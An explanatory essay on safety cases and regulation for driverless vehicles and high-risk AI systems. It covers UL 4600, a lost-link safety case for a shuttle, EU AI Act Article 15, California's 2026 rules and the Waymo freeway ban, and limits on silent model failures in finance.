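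UL 4600 covers driverless vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its main requirement is a safety case for the product in a stated environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL reports that the third edition also added requirements on behaviour after an incident and refined one form of safety performance indicator. These indicators are measurements taken in use that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The standard's scope, on the website of ANSI, the US standards institute, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

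Compliance with UL 4600 doesn't establish a particular accident rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, not zero.

### A safety case for a lost link

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Hawkins and colleagues provide a pattern for a system that leaves its intended operating context. The system must recognise that it is leaving, follow a strategy that keeps it safe outside that context, and stay safe during the transitions. The table applies the pattern to a campus shuttle, with illustrative evidence. The overall claim is that the shuttle, travelling on its mapped route at up to 25 km/h, remains acceptably safe after it loses its communication link.

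| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects a lost link within half a second | It detected all 600 injected link failures | The modem may keep sending heartbeats after the operator's program has crashed |
| It can reach a safe stopping place | It did so from 2,000 simulated points on the route | Roadworks or other stopped shuttles may occupy the kerb |
| Its fallback needs nothing that fails with the link | Engineers reviewed the design and drove the route with the modem switched off | Position corrections may come over the same network, and a short test may not show the drift |
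| It resumes safely when the link returns | It passed 300 reconnection tests | A command from before the outage may arrive late, and the shuttle may carry it out |

Engineers call such objections defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A recording of a shuttle failing to detect a lost link would rebut the claim about detection, while learning that all 600 tests used one radio in one garage would undercut it. The tests seem to show a missed-detection rate of at most 0.5% (3/600), but that figure assumes that the trials were independent and resembled failures on the road.

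If the shuttle relies on an attendant to take over, the safety case must also show that the attendant has enough time to do so. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable control of an automated car's steering. At 25 km/h, the shuttle would travel about 240 metres in that time.

The overall claim is also true only if all four smaller claims are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 81%. A missing claim is a bigger problem because it isn't included in the calculation. The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues concentrates on a single system and doesn't explicitly cover several working together. A maker could therefore complete the pattern for one shuttle without considering what happens when 40 shuttles lose their communication links and try to pull over at the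 same kerb.

### Confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

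Supporters of safety cases accept part of this criticism. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, calls confirmation bias a "natural concern" and notes that outside reviews usually happen only periodically, mostly near the end. It recommends a documented search throughout development for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe. Supporters also point out that a written argument lets a reviewer challenge a particular assumption. If a maker offers only test results, nobody may notice that every test was run with a free kerb.

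The search for defeaters, or objections to a safety case, can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search is open to confirmation bias and depends on who the reviewers are. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each objection and reports that the form exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies. Two case studies are too few to show that such forms keep unsafe systems out of use.

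The supporters' reply also depends on who may read the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't require a company to show it to the public, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The same page describes an assessor who mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while people within the development team assess its technical substance. That leaves much of the technical judgement to the people most exposed to confirmation bias. The engineers also decide whether the risk is acceptable, although passengers and other road users bear much of it, as Hawkins and colleagues observe.

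A written safety case is still better than unexplained test results, because a reviewer can challenge each claim in it. But it offers little protection against bias unless someone outside the development team has the access, expertise and time to challenge those claims before the vehicles enter service. For the shuttle, that reviewer should be free to add claims as well as test the existing ones, because the table leaves out the rest of the fleet, which is its most dangerous omission.

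## What laws and regulators require

A regulator can require a company to explain how its system handles a fault, or it can set a limit the system must meet, such as the longest time a stopped car may block a junction. Most current rules on lost communication and similar faults require an explanation and let the company set its own limits.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They can meet it through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but don't have to use this method.

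High-risk systems include AI systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of water and electricity supplies. They also include AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, and the European Commission only has to take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that law.

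These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU agreed to delay them, as Shelby (2026) explains in *The AI Resilience Gap*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but it doesn't define how much protection is enough. Suppose an AI system that controls a town's water pumps fails for ten hours a year. A backup controller might cut this to one hour, and a separate power supply for the backup might cut it to five minutes (illustrative figures). Both are possible at a price, and the article doesn't specify how much a provider must spend, which faults it must consider or how much service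 must continue when they occur. The Act also requires tests against thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses the thresholds. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

Harmonised standards should make the duty more specific, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and the lack of standards was a main reason the Commission proposed delaying the duties.

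A company that builds a high-risk system on another firm's language model is responsible for the whole system. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for such companies. They warn that a company may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the company's evidence of robustness may apply to a model it no longer uses.

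### California's rules for driverless vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. The table combines this announcement with the DMV's rules for commercial service and for remote staff.

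| Situation | What the company must do | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded link | Certify that it monitors the link continuously and has a redundant network; describe what the car can do without the link | How soon the car must react and where it may stop |
| Failure of the driving system | Describe how the car comes to a controlled stop, away from active lanes "to the extent practicable" | When leaving the lane counts as practicable |
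| Requests for remote assistance | Describe how it decides how many staff must be available | The number of staff and the longest wait |
| Call from emergency services | Answer within 30 seconds | How soon the car must move |
| Emergency order to avoid an area | Direct its cars to leave within two minutes | How soon the cars must be gone |

The 30-second and two-minute limits apply to how quickly the company responds, not how quickly the car does. The 30-second limit took effect on 1 July 2026. Under it, the dispatchers who called Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco blackout would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total for answers. But a car could still block the street if the person who answers can't move it.

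The rule on emergency areas became weaker during drafting. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft showing both deleted and new wording, replaces a ban on driving in an emergency area with a requirement that companies direct their cars to leave or avoid it. According to the DMV's announcement, cars may not enter such an area, and the DMV can restrict a company's permit for violations. The change matters if the phone network is down, because a company could send the direction on time without any car receiving it.

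The same draft changes the definition of a minimal risk condition from a "low-risk operating condition" to a "stable, stopped condition". A car stopped in a live traffic lane can meet the new definition.

Companies must also report more data, including any "immobilization", in which a car stops in an active lane, can't continue and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it away (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time.

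This definition would exclude most of the long stops during the blackout, because nearly all of them ended when the car drove on by itself. Such a stop wouldn't count even if the car had blocked a junction for half an hour. A report on every long stop in a traffic lane would give the state a better warning of the next backlog.

San Francisco asked for statewide standards in July 2026, the month of the fireworks traffic jam. Such standards could fill some of the gaps in the table, for example by setting a maximum wait for remote assistance.

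### Remote driving and the UN regulation

Germany's ordinance on remote driving, in force since December 2025, requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails but doesn't specify what the manoeuvre must achieve. This leaves open how hard the car should brake, although simulations by Brettin and colleagues showed that braking strength strongly affects the risk of a collision. A useful requirement would have to limit the danger both behind the car and in front of it.

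The UN regulation on automated driving, which UNECE adopted in June 2026, requires a safety case. It can't take effect before late December 2026, because the agreement governing such regulations requires at least six months to pass after member countries receive formal notice. If more than a fifth of those countries object, it won't take effect. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so the regulation won't bind American companies at home.

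### The order against Waymo

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules, according to the California State Assembly. It can now also limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict the hours, areas, types of road and weather in which the fleet operates. In November, it used this power to take Waymo's driverless cars off freeways.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from state freeways. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from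 freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The January draft of the rules defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the DMV investigates, so no injury or collision needs to have happened yet. Three cars among construction workers could reasonably meet that definition.

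The DMV also had reason to doubt that Waymo could fix the problem quickly. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that, according to the recall filing, Waymo cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. The DMV stressed that the latest incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026).

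To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The announced conditions specify this behaviour but no pass rate. By the earlier calculation for failure-free trials, driving through about 300 independent construction zones without an incursion would support a failure rate below 1%. Waymo can collect some of this evidence safely because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

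The California DMV's order barring Waymo from freeways applies only in that state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, but construction zones make up only a small part of those miles.

Police officers can issue the company a notice of noncompliance for a single violation. According to the California State Assembly paper, these notices carry no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. A human driver who commits the same violation can be fined and eventually lose their licence.

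China suspended permits for driverless vehicles in 2026 and later resumed them. California's restriction is narrower, since it lets Waymo continue on ordinary streets and identifies the behaviour the company must correct.

### Wrong answers as a form of outage

Financial regulators already limit how long an important service may be unavailable. In the UK, a firm must set an "impact tolerance" for each such service, the most disruption it can accept, and show that it can stay within this limit in severe but plausible conditions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. Shelby observes that both sets of rules apply to AI systems that support financial services, so firms can't wait for the delayed duties in the AI Act.

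A limit on downtime doesn't cover silent failures, in which a system keeps running but makes more errors. Suppose a bank decides 1,000 loan applications a day and allows one day of downtime. A two-day outage would breach the limit and delay 2,000 decisions. But if a change in the bank's customers raised its model's error rate from 2% to 6%, the bank would make 1,200 extra wrong decisions in 30 days without breaching the limit.

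Shelby proposes that impact tolerances should cover correctness as well as availability. A firm would decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before it counts as failed, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and switch to a fallback when the model reaches that limit. In the example, a limit of 200 extra wrong decisions would trigger the fallback after five days.

Wrong decisions are hard to count in time. A bank may not learn for months whether a borrower will repay, and it may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have. Shelby suggests testing the model regularly on cases with known answers. This can reveal that a supplier has changed the model, but it could miss a new group of customers, because the test cases come from earlier customers. Monitoring the inputs can reveal the new group but not a changed model, so the bank needs both checks. Even then, it can only estimate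 when it has reached the limit.

The fallback also needs people or software that can do the AI system's work. Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". If a bank scraps its rule-based system for spotting suspicious payments after replacing it with a learned model, the bank may have nothing to switch to. A call centre works as a fallback for a customer-service chatbot only while the bank keeps enough staff to handle the calls.

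Shelby's framework is a proposal, and its examples are stylised rather than tests at real firms. It also lets each firm set its own thresholds, so two banks could choose very different ones for the same service.

### Paperwork, tests and the case for flexibility

Most of the rules described here rely on documents. In California, a company submits a description of its safety case and the evidence behind it, and the DMV may consult outside experts. The company also certifies that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that its vehicles are safe. The DMV must then find that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define this term.

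California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires at least 50,000 test miles for most light vehicles before commercial service. Even if a company completed them without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about one per 16,700 miles. Only about half a mile of the testing would take place during a major outage, given the share of outage driving assumed earlier.

The main argument against detailed rules is that they can become outdated or require the wrong design. Shelby explains that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write rules specific to AI because it considers prescriptive regulation a poor fit for technology that changes within months. A rule requiring human confirmation at every dark traffic signal might have seemed cautious in 2025, but it would have mandated the design that caused the backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

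Delaying driverless cars can also lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. According to Potter, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so driverless cars could save many lives if independent evidence confirms such figures. Companies sometimes welcome regulation. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that the truck developer Aurora welcomed California's new rules because they open a path to driverless freight.

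These arguments count much more against rules that dictate a design than against rules that limit results. If no car may block a junction for more than two minutes, one company could comply by hiring more staff and another by giving its cars more authority. A regulator could partly test compliance by cutting the link to a single car at random points on its route. To check whether cars would meet the limit in a blackout, it would also need a simulation or an exercise in which hundreds of cars request help at once.
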